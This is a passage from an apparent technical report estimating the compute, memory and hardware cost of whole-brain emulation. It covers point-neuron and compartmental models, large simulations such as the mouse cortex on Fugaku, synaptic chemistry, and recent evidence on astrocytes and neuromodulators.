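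His odds are for a different goal from emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate the difference with ordinary software. An emulator can reproduce the result of a calculation on its own processor, skipping the original machine's internal steps, but it may have to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce the look of an analogue video effect.

A system can match human performance without copying how the brain works. Its programmers may replace a brain circuit with any algorithm that does the same job with less computation, set the connection strengths by training, and leave out whatever the tasks don't require. The finished system can have different memories, habits and mistakes from any real person. An emulation of a particular person has to reproduce that person's, and its builders cannot safely discard a synapse without knowing what it contributes. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's odds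 that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance should therefore give lower odds that it is enough to emulate a particular person.

### From a mouse neuron to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the compute and memory needed per neuron for models ranging from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. By their estimates, a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would need roughly 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB.

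Multiplying the same per-neuron figures by 86 billion gives a human brain:

- Speed: 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Memory: 1,300 to 2,600 TB

This assumes that an average human neuron needs as much memory as an average mouse neuron, which depends mainly on how many synapses each has. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so the memory needed could be several times higher.

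*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the same report, gives similar memory figures but much higher speeds, at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse and about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human. The mouse figure is 50 to 100 times the one in the full report, and the summary does not explain the difference.

Spike-driven updating is the most likely reason. The summary's synapse density implies about 3,000 synapses per mouse neuron, so 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron works out to between 100 and 1,300 operations per second for each synapse. That is too few to update a synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, which would take at least 10,000. The higher speeds are about right for a program that updates every synapse that often, with two to five operations per update.

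### Memory and the links between chips

On the lower figures, one modern GPU is fast enough for a mouse brain, but the model does not fit in its 288 gigabytes of memory and needs four to eight GPUs. Memory is also the limit at human scale. At peak speed, 3 to 37 of the Vera Rubin racks from the previous section could do the arithmetic, but holding the model takes 62 to 125. That many racks would cost $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion at Bernstein's data-centre prices. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, allows more hardware, about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, but still expects the human model to spend most of its time moving data.

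This imbalance arose over decades of uneven progress. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. In 2004, the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator had 10 TB of memory and a speed of 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. For each unit of speed, the 2025 brain model needs 2 to 16 times as much memory as El Capitan has.

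Machines designed around spikes run into the same limit. Hala Point, a system built from Intel's Loihi chips, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but storing 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300.

Delivering the spikes is a separate difficulty, because a neuron's targets may sit on thousands of different processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a human-scale simulation on LineShine, reports measurements of this traffic. The simulation divided the model into about 295,000 processes, each of which sent spikes to 19,000 others on average, in messages that averaged 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, and messages this small would use about 4% of the available bandwidth.

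Their program bundles messages travelling the same way. It also uses the delays along axons, which average 76 time steps in the model, to send spikes early while the processors do other work. These changes made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard broadcasting routines did. The simulation still sustained only 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. That is close to LineShine's score on the conjugate-gradient benchmark.

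An emulation could not use all of their memory-saving methods. In a test on under 1% of the brain's regions, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% of its previous level by not storing synapses. The program regenerates each neuron's synapses from a random seed whenever the neuron fires, and the same seed always gives the same synapses. This works because the synapses are random and never change. A person's synapses would come from a scan, and learning would keep altering them, so the computer would have to store every one.

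### Simulations at human scale

Researchers have simulated networks of point neurons at or near the human neuron count. Yamazaki and colleagues modelled the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Lu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues each modelled the whole brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamazaki and colleagues, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower than real time |
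| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing time for the main part of the run but do not say how much brain time it covered, so readers cannot calculate the slowdown. Their model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and those nodes have about 2,700 TB of memory in total, close to the top of the range scaled up from the mouse.

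Lu and colleagues ran their model at average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. The slowdown varied by less than a factor of two over that fourfold range, so much of the running time must go to work that does not depend on the number of spikes. Schons adds that they simulated about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at the slowest speed. He also says they had to cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, which he estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

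None of the three used a map of real synapses, because no such map of a human brain exists. Yamazaki and colleagues drew connections from statistical distributions based on anatomical studies. Lu and colleagues inferred theirs from brain scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would hold nearly two million neurons at the brain's average density. Feng and colleagues also took the broad pattern of connections from MRI, then drew the strengths and delays at random. They left out synaptic learning because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across the whole brain.

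The checks against biology were correspondingly loose. In the cerebellum model, the main output neurons fired 50 to 80 times a second during a simulated eye reflex. This is within the range of 20 to 100 seen in various animals, but many different circuits could produce rates in that range.

Lu and colleagues compared their model's activity with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen over seconds and cannot detect individual spikes. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. But they had tuned the model to match fMRI data, so the agreement is weak evidence that the underlying circuits are right. The model also predicted people's emotional ratings of images, with a correlation of about 0.66.

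Feng and colleagues offer the least biological evidence of the three. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons, fewer than one in ten million of those in the model, and describe how the patterns differ between a normal and an epileptic version. They do not compare the results numerically with recordings from real neurons, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI.

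These runs are good evidence that existing machines can hold a human number of point neurons and something near a human number of synapses. They cannot show whether point neurons are detailed enough, because if a simulation fails to behave like a brain, the invented wiring could just as easily be the cause. Testing that requires measured wiring, which researchers already have for the fruit fly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an integrate-and-fire model of the whole fly brain built from a connectome.

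## Neurons divided into compartments

Compartmental models, the usual kind at level 5, can represent a signal that is strong at the tip of one dendrite and faint at the cell body, which a point neuron cannot do because it has only one voltage. The computing resources they need depend mainly on the number of compartments per neuron, which ranges from two to several thousand in published models.

### The equations for one compartment

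Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across a patch of membrane in 1952. Computing a single spike then took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Ten years later, according to Ben-Shalom and colleagues, Wilfrid Rall used the theory of electrical cables to describe how such patches connect to form a branching neuron.

To build and run a compartmental model, a modeller does the following:

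1. Cut the neuron's branches into lengths short enough that the voltage is almost the same throughout each one.
2. Give each compartment a capacitance, which stores charge, and a conductance for every type of ion channel in its membrane. Conductance measures how easily current flows.
3. Join each compartment to its neighbours with another conductance, which represents the fluid inside the branch.
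4. Add the current from any synapses on the compartment.
5. Calculate every voltage and channel state a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeat.

For compartment i, with neighbours j, the equation is

C dV_i/dt = −g_Na m³h (V_i − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V_i − E_K) − g_L (V_i − E_L) + I_syn + Σ_j g_ij (V_j − V_i)

The first three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance that type of channel can provide, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and give the fraction of the channels' gates that are open. In this model a sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open, so m³h is the fraction of sodium channels conducting. Each gate follows an equation of the same form:

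dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V) m

Here α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. A small rise in voltage quickly opens the m gates, letting in sodium, which raises the voltage further. The spike ends as the h gates close and the n gates open, both of which happen more slowly.

The last term in the voltage equation is the axial current, which flows along the inside of the branch. If a neighbouring compartment's voltage is 20 mV higher and the conductance between the two is 10 nanosiemens, 0.2 nanoamps flow in. Without this term, the compartments would be unconnected.

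Each compartment therefore has at least four state variables: V, m, h and n. Real neurons have many more types of channel, and each adds its own gates. The equations assume that channels act independently and that their gates respond only to voltage, or sometimes to calcium.

Because voltages in neighbouring compartments affect each other, simulators usually solve for all of a neuron's compartments together. This keeps the calculation stable but requires updating every branch at every time step, including the quiet ones. Spike-driven updating therefore does not offer the large savings for branches that it does for simple synapses. Longer steps would reduce the work, but according to the documentation for NEURON, a widely used simulator, one of its methods can produce false oscillations when the step is too long. NEURON also offers methods that adjust the step as they run to keep the error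 within a set limit.

### How short a compartment must be

A steady voltage applied at one point on a dendrite fades with distance x:

V(x) = V_0 exp(−x/λ)

The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value. It depends on the diameter d of the branch, the resistance R_M of a square metre of its membrane and the resistance R_A of the fluid inside it:

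λ = √((d/4) × R_M/R_A)

Sandberg and Bostrom give the common guideline that a compartment should be between a twentieth and a tenth of the length constant λ. At those lengths, a steady voltage changes by roughly 5% to 10% from one compartment to the next. A dendrite 2 micrometres thick, with R_M = 2 ohm square metres and R_A = 1.5 ohm metres, has a length constant of 0.82 millimetres, so its compartments should be between 41 and 82 micrometres long.

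Rapid signals fade over shorter distances because the membrane's capacitance absorbs some of the current. NEURON's *Using the d_lambda Rule* therefore recommends segments no longer than a tenth of the length constant for a signal that oscillates 100 times a second. For the same dendrite, with a typical membrane capacitance, that is about 33 micrometres. This length is only a first guess, and a careful modeller repeatedly triples the number of segments and reruns the simulation until the results stop changing.

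A neuron with 10 millimetres of such dendrite would need about 300 compartments. In heavily branched cells, branch points can be so close together that compartments must be 10 micrometres long or less, which would bring the total to 1,000 or more.

Neither figure is close to the 10,000 compartments per neuron in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom used the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, since every synapse has its own dynamics. This makes sense if the model has to track each synapse separately, but it gives far more compartments than the length-constant rule requires, and many synapses could share one compartment's voltage while keeping their own state variables. With the more recent average of 2,000 synapses per neuron, even one compartment per synapse gives a fifth of the roadmap's total.

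### From two compartments to ten thousand

Many modellers use very few compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues' published estimates for a mouse brain use at most five. The cortical model in *Neurons* uses seven or nine for its pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and one for its inhibitory basket cells.

At the 1,200 operations per millisecond that Izhikevich counted for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, each compartment takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. The table applies this to 86 billion neurons and converts the result to money using the 2026 racks from earlier, running at peak speed:

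| Compartments per neuron | Compartments in the brain | FLOP/s | Cost of the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^17 | $0.3 billion |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10^11 | 5.2 × 10^17 | $0.7 billion |
| 300 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3.1 × 10^19 | $44 billion |
| 2,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^20 | $290 billion |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^21 | $1.5 trillion |

With two to five compartments per neuron, the machine need be no larger than one for point neurons, because the arithmetic would take 22 to 55 racks and storing the synapses already takes 62 to 125. But going from five compartments to 10,000 multiplies the arithmetic by 2,000. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, suggested in May 2026 that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre. On these figures, a data centre could simulate 300 compartments per neuron but not 10,000.

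A modeller could also divide large neurons into many compartments and small ones into few. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that the human cortex has 21 billion neurons. Most of the brain's other neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with a few short dendrites. Giving each cortical neuron 300 compartments and every other neuron five would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a quarter of the compute needed to give every neuron 300.

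The bottom row of the table also explains a puzzling estimate in the roadmap. In an appendix of estimates of the brain's computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model of 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and give a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They multiplied 10^15 compartments by 1,200 operations but overlooked that those operations cover one millisecond, not one second, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Their memory figure, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, is too high by a factor of 10^11, as if they had multiplied by the number of neurons twice. At 14 bytes each, 10^15 compartments need 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 TB.

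Once corrected, the appendix no longer implies that compartment models need about as much computation as point neurons. The correction also helps check the roadmap's main estimate for level 5, which is printed as 10^22 FLOP/s but comes to 10^21 if its stated units are taken literally. The corrected appendix figure is within 20% of 10^21, so the printed total is probably ten times higher than Sandberg and Bostrom's own assumptions support.

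### The case that dendrites compute

Some ion channels and receptors in dendrites respond to the local voltage, which lets one branch react to a combination of inputs before the rest of the cell does. If dendrites only carried current to the cell body, two compartments might well be enough.

The best-known example is the NMDA receptor, which is found at many excitatory synapses. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks its channel. Current flows only if a neurotransmitter has bound to the receptor and the local voltage has risen enough to push the magnesium out. Several neighbouring synapses that fire together can therefore produce a larger response than the sum of their separate effects, while the same number of synapses scattered over the cell may not.

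A small example shows why a point neuron cannot copy this. Suppose synapses A and B lie on one branch and C and D on another. The neuron fires if A and B are active together, or C and D, but not if A and C are, or B and D. A point neuron gives each synapse a weight w and fires when the sum reaches a threshold θ. It would need

w_A + w_B ≥ θ and w_C + w_D ≥ θ

w_A + w_C < θ and w_B + w_D < θ

Adding the two conditions on the first line shows that the four weights must total at least 2θ, while adding the two on the second line shows that they must total less than 2θ, so no set of weights can satisfy all four conditions. A neuron whose branches each apply their own threshold can easily produce the required responses, because it works like a small network of point neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite several studies of such "dendritic computing" and think it may be a significant function that no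 single-compartment model can capture.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a neuron's behaviour is in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They began with a detailed compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex and fed it random patterns of incoming spikes. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output with millisecond precision from the same inputs. A network needed five to eight layers to do this well. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

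The second result is that most of the complexity comes from one type of receptor acting in branching dendrites, so a modeller who wants to simplify the neuron knows to keep those receptors and the branching.

Neither result shows that a brain emulation needs thousands of compartments. The networks were imitating another computer model, which may be wrong about where a real neuron's channels and receptors are. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are also among the largest cells in the cortex, so other neurons may need fewer compartments. Random input may include combinations that a neuron rarely receives in a living brain, and a simpler model could be accurate enough for the input it does receive there.

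### Cheaper substitutes for a detailed neuron

A deep network that predicts a neuron's spikes could replace the neuron's equations. The number of layers says little about whether this saves money, because the cost depends on the number of weights, the adjustable connection strengths within the network. If the computer uses each weight once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the cost is

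FLOP/s per neuron = 2,000 × weights

A neuron with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes 12 billion FLOP/s, so a network replacing it takes less compute if it has fewer than 6 million weights. The limit is 180,000 weights for a neuron with 300 compartments. A first layer of 128 units, each reading 2,000 synapses over the previous 50 milliseconds, would exceed both limits with 12.8 million weights. But synapses are silent most of the time, and a program can skip the multiplications by zero. At 4 spikes per second, the window would contain only 400 spikes, and the first layer would need about 51,000 additions per millisecond instead of 25.6 million operations.

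Memory could be a worse problem than arithmetic. A separate network of 6 million one-byte weights for each of 86 billion neurons would take up about 516,000 TB, nearly 40 times the corrected appendix figure for compartments. Neurons of the same type could share one network, but no two have the same branches. The shared network would therefore need a description of each neuron's shape as an extra input, or the emulation would lose the effects of those differences.

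The older approach is to simplify the neuron itself. Rall showed that a branching tree can behave exactly like one unbranched cylinder if all its branches end at the same electrical distance from the cell body and their diameters follow a rule. At each fork, the parent branch's diameter raised to the power 3/2 must equal the sum of the daughter branches' diameters, each raised to the same power. The result also requires a membrane that only leaks and inputs spread evenly over branches at equal distances, so it doesn't hold for neurons with voltage-dependent receptors or clustered synapses.

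Sandberg and Bostrom also cite a 2006 review by Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, who judged that models with a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter for specific tasks. The possible exceptions were some forms of nonlinear processing in dendrites, the subject of the NMDA experiment.

Learning is a harder test for any substitute. A network trained to predict spikes does not have to produce the right voltage or calcium level in the dendrites. In realistic models, those local quantities interact with the conductance at each synapse, which makes it hard to separate the equations for firing from those for learning. A substitute might match a neuron perfectly for a minute and then diverge as the synapses change, unless its builders also train it to supply whatever the learning rule requires.

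By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a network of this kind only simulates the neuron at level 5, because its internal workings differ from the cell's. At level 4, where the neuron is the basic unit, it could still be part of an emulation, as a more elaborate update rule. Whether the saving is legitimate therefore depends on whether there is scale separation at the cell's boundary.

### Large simulations with branching neurons

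Simulations of detailed neurons have long been much smaller or much slower than those of point neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one from 2000 that had only 16 Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, but modeled them with 4,500 compartments.

| Simulation | Neurons | Compartments per neuron | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, 2000 | 16 Purkinje cells, with input from 244,000 granule cells | 4,500 in the Purkinje cells | Not stated | Cray, 128 processors | 4,500 |
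| Simplified cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 6 | 11 billion | Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Blue Brain column, 2006 | 10,000 | Not stated | 100 million | Blue Gene, 8,000 processors | Not stated |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | Hundreds | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |

For the 2006 cortex model, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the machine's nominal speed by the number of neurons and get 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron. But the simulation ran at 1/5,942 of real time. Running it in real time would have taken about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, some 400 times what the Hodgkin-Huxley equations require for six compartments. Most of the load came from the synapses, each with three state variables, and real programs leave much of a machine's nominal speed unused.

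#### Blue Brain

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by Henry Markram, set out to model a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, in full biological detail. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram and colleagues described about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from the cortex of a young rat. They sorted the neurons into 207 types by shape and firing pattern. They reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory findings even though they had not tuned its parameters to fit them.

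That is stronger evidence than matching data used to build the model. But the wiring was generated from statistical rules rather than traced from one animal, so the comparison shows only how well the model captures the typical behavior of such tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a later Blue Brain model, published by Isbister and colleagues in 2024, that recreated five laboratory experiments.

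Hardware no longer limits work at this scale. *Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance* reports tests of a mouse motor cortex model with 10,651 detailed neurons and 38 million synapses. The CPU-only tests ran on two rented cloud servers, whereas the first Blue Brain column had occupied a supercomputer.

#### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

Anton Arkhipov and Tadashi Yamazaki led the largest run so far, a collaboration between the Allen Institute and Japanese partners. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions. Two Allen Institute databases supplied the neurons' properties and the broad pattern of their connections. The Japanese version of the announcement adds that the neurons have 15 types of ion channel and changing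 calcium levels.

The team simulated one second of activity in no more than 32 seconds. Arkhipov told GeekWire that much smaller models of this type often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Feng and colleagues put the program's estimated speed at about 7 petaFLOP/s. If that figure and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, each neuron took roughly 25 billion operations per simulated second. Scaling up by neuron count gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, or 5 × 10^20 for the cortex alone. These are the most direct estimates available for level 5, since they come from a working program. The table of compartment counts may underestimate the computation needed. With 500 compartments per neuron, 25 billion operations would be 50 million per compartment, about 40 times the figure used in the table. The extra channels and 2,900 synapses per neuron explain part of the difference.

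Even that estimate assumes the hardware spends all its capacity on useful arithmetic. Fugaku ran at about 2% of its Linpack speed, so a machine with the same efficiency would need a Linpack speed of around 10^23 FLOP/s to run a whole human brain this way in real time.

Arkhipov also says that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full Fugaku system, meaning that the system has enough memory to hold the model. If running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours.

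The mouse model includes less biological detail than its number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the developers of the simulation software, states that the run used the "perisomatic" type of neuron. In these models, according to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the main ion channels are around the cell body, and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one. The software supports only one simple type of synapse, whose conductance rises and falls on a fixed schedule after each spike. It has no term for the voltage-dependent block that distinguishes NMDA receptors. The simulation therefore does the extra computation that branching dendrites require but omits the mechanism that is the best reason to include them.

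The model's match to real brains is untested. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* explains that modellers tune perisomatic neurons to reproduce the firing patterns of individual cells, but accurate models of single cells do not guarantee a realistic model of the cortex. The university's announcement gives the model's size but no comparison with recorded cortical activity. The software accepts only a constant current as input, so the team could not have fed the model the spikes that a mouse's eyes or whiskers would send.

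Researchers have made such a comparison for a smaller Allen Institute model of the mouse visual cortex. It contains about 230,000 neurons, of which Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 52,000 as detailed and 179,000 as point neurons. Its builders matched electrical signals from living mice more closely by adding feedback from a higher cortical area, which was missing wiring that finer compartments would not have supplied.

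Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or inaccurate. He said the mouse cortex model lacks detailed sensory input, synapses that change with experience, and neuromodulators.

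## Synaptic molecules, proteins and gene expression

Learning and neuromodulation, both missing from the mouse cortex model, depend on chemistry inside and between cells. These chemical processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days. A model that recalculates all of them at the fastest rate needs an extremely large amount of computation, but one that updates each process at a rate suited to its speed may need little more than a model of spikes.

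### How a synapse changes

Many synapses weaken or strengthen for a short time when spikes arrive in quick succession. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that this short-term adaptation helps with hearing and motor control. In a standard model by Tsodyks and Markram, a synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then refills. If R is the fraction of the stock available and each spike uses a fraction U of it, the response to a spike is

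response = A × U × R

where A is the largest response the synapse can give. Suppose U is 0.5, the stock refills with a time constant of 500 milliseconds, and spikes arrive 50 milliseconds apart. The second response is then 55% as large as the first, and the third is 34% as large. Adaptation of this kind adds only one to three state variables to each synapse.

Changes that last for hours or longer need a signalling cascade, a chain of reactions in which one molecule activates the next. *Temporal Sensitivity of Protein Kinase A Activation in Late-Phase Long Term Potentiation* models the main steps in the hippocampus, a region important for memory:

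1. NMDA receptors open and let calcium into the receiving neuron.
2. Calcium binds to a protein called calmodulin, which activates CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins.
3. Calcium and dopamine together increase production of a small molecule called cAMP, which activates a second such enzyme, PKA.
4. PKA indirectly blocks an enzyme that would otherwise strip the phosphate from CaMKII, so CaMKII stays active for longer.

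CaMKII and PKA also attach phosphate groups to AMPA receptors, which carry much of the current at excitatory synapses. According to *Evaluation and comparison of methods for neuronal parameter optimization*, these groups determine where the receptors sit and how much current each one passes. Calcium also activates an enzyme that removes the phosphate groups, so a calcium signal can strengthen or weaken a synapse, depending on the signal's size and timing.

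Simpler learning rules do not model the chemistry of the synapse. Under one such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the basic rule cannot capture effects that depend on firing frequency or on bursts. More advanced rules include the effects of several spikes at once or of the calcium that enters the synapse.

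### What synapse models cost

*Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* describes models of synaptic chemistry that range from a single reaction to several hundred. The table compares four levels of complexity for a brain with 170 trillion synapses, assuming ten operations and one byte per state variable and an average of 4 spikes per second. A synapse with five state variables might store its strength, transmitter stock, release probability, calcium level and a trace of recent spikes. The costs are for the 2026 hardware described earlier, running at peak speed, and are based on either arithmetic or memory, whichever needs more racks. They exclude the neurons and the addresses that record what each synapse connects to.

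| Synapse model | State variables | When the program updates it | FLOP/s | Memory (TB) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 1 | On each incoming spike | 6.8 × 10^15 | 170 | $0.1 billion |
| A handful of variables | 5 | On each spike of either neuron | 6.8 × 10^16 | 850 | $0.5 billion |
| Small cascade | 30 | Every 0.1 milliseconds | 5.1 × 10^20 | 5,100 | $730 billion |
| Large cascade | 204 | Every 0.1 milliseconds | 3.5 × 10^21 | 35,000 | $4.9 trillion |

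The small cascade needs 7,500 times as much arithmetic as the model with five variables. The extra substances account for only a factor of six, and the remaining factor of 1,250 comes from updating them 10,000 times a second instead of eight.

Some of the reactions may need the short time step because calcium binds quickly, but many others take seconds or minutes. If the program could update the whole cascade every 10 milliseconds, the small version would cost about $7 billion and the large one $49 billion.

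The large cascade corresponds to a model with 204 molecular species, 261 reactions and 412 reaction rates in *Evaluation and comparison of methods for neuronal parameter optimization*. Measuring those rates may be harder than computing the reactions. *A unified computational model for cortical post-synaptic plasticity* covers the same kinds of pathway in the cortex, but its reaction descriptions come from models of the hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum.

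A full cascade may also be unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom report that researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to synaptic plasticity, but suggest that many of these may be redundant ways of doing a few jobs, such as starting and maintaining a change. They think it very likely that strength alone is too simple a model of a synapse, and that a few state variables would cover most observed behaviour. They leave open whether an emulation needs more detail than this.

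### The complications listed in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom also judged which other features of the brain an emulation might need, and how hard each would be to include:

| Complication | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor: some extra tissue to scan |
| Synaptic adaptation | Very likely | Minor: extra state variables |
| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor: similar to known ones |
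| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor: similar to known ones |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium: diffusion models and fine geometry |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium: data on metabolism |
| New neurons and remodelling | Somewhat likely | Medium: models of cell growth |
| Glia | Possible | Minor: more compartments, on a slower timescale |
| Ephaptic effects | Possible | Medium: fine-grained electrical fields |
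| Dynamical state | Very unlikely | Profound: rules out most scanning methods |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound: needs quantum computers |
| Analogue computation | Very unlikely | Profound: needs analogue hardware |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

Volume transmission means signalling by chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells. Ephaptic effects are the direct influence of one neuron's electric field on its neighbours. Dynamical state is the brain's activity at the moment of scanning.

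These are informal guesses, and the roadmap assigns them no probabilities. The list also omits signalling cascades and gene expression, two of the most expensive possibilities.

The difficulty ratings mostly describe the work of adding a feature to a model once researchers understand it. Sandberg and Bostrom rate unknown neuromodulators as minor, for instance, but elsewhere in the roadmap they call building quantitative models of how neuromodulators interact "a sizeable challenge". The number of unknown neuromodulators is probably limited. In 2003, some 150 to 200 receptors had no known partner, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that matching them all would reveal about 50 more transmitters.

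Volume transmission is cheaper to emulate than it looks. The roadmap proposes dividing the brain into cubes and tracking the chemicals in each one. It lists 1.4 × 10^18 cubes for a width of 10 micrometres, but its own formula gives 1.4 × 10^12. With the smaller number, storing the concentrations of 200 chemicals in every cube takes 280 TB. Updating them 100 times a second, at ten operations per concentration, takes 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about $0.4 billion of hardware.

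A 10-micrometre grid would be fine enough for nitric oxide, which can spread 100 to 200 micrometres from its source. It may be too coarse for dopamine, which other cells can detect only within about 20 micrometres of its source. A one-micrometre grid would have a thousand times as many cubes and would need more frequent updates.

### Neuromodulators and glia since 2008

Experiments published since 2024 strengthen the case for including both neuromodulators and glia. They also suggest that modellers cannot treat the two separately.

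Much of the evidence concerns norepinephrine, a neuromodulator that affects arousal, and astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu et al., 2024) reports that synapses in mice stopped responding to norepinephrine when its receptors were removed from astrocytes. Three ways of silencing astrocytes had the same result. The effect did not depend on the receptors on neurons, so a model that gave only neurons these receptors would have the wrong mechanism, even if it were tuned to produce the right response.

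*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* describes a similar pathway in young zebrafish. When a fish swims without moving forward, norepinephrine first excites the brain and then makes the fish give up. It does the latter by causing astroglia, the fish equivalent of astrocytes, to release ATP. The ATP turns into adenosine, which acts on neurons to suppress swimming. According to Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes Control Behavior Through Slow Brain Signaling*, this takes seconds to minutes. A model would therefore not need to update this pathway every millisecond.

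A missing neuromodulator might also go unnoticed in routine tests. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that destroying a group of norepinephrine neurons in zebrafish almost abolished the effect of low oxygen on fast activity in neurons and astroglia across the brain, but made less difference when oxygen was normal. A model without those neurons might match recordings made at normal oxygen levels but fail when oxygen fell.

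Two mouse studies suggest that astrocytes may hold information of their own. NYU Langone Health's *Brain Support Cells Form Previously Unknown Network* (2026) describes specific astrocyte networks that link distant brain regions, including some that neurons do not connect directly. When researchers trimmed the whiskers on one side of a mouse's face, one network shrank and connected to different astrocytes. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Overturn Decades-Old Belief About the Brain’s So-Called Support Cells* (2026) covers a study of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Strengthening or weakening the signals from astrocytes to neurons there made fear memories stronger or weaker.

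If astrocytes store part of a memory, an emulation of a particular person needs the state of that person's astrocytes. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that some researchers now argue that they do. The fear experiment does not settle whether they do, because an astrocyte could control how strongly neurons express a memory without storing any of it. The tracing experiment shows that the networks are specific and can change, but not what information they carry.

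On this evidence, "possible" is too low a rating for glia. An emulation will probably need at least a simple model of astrocytes to respond to neuromodulators as a real brain does. But the results come from mice and fish, and nobody has shown that a model must track each astrocyte in detail rather than the average state of a small region.

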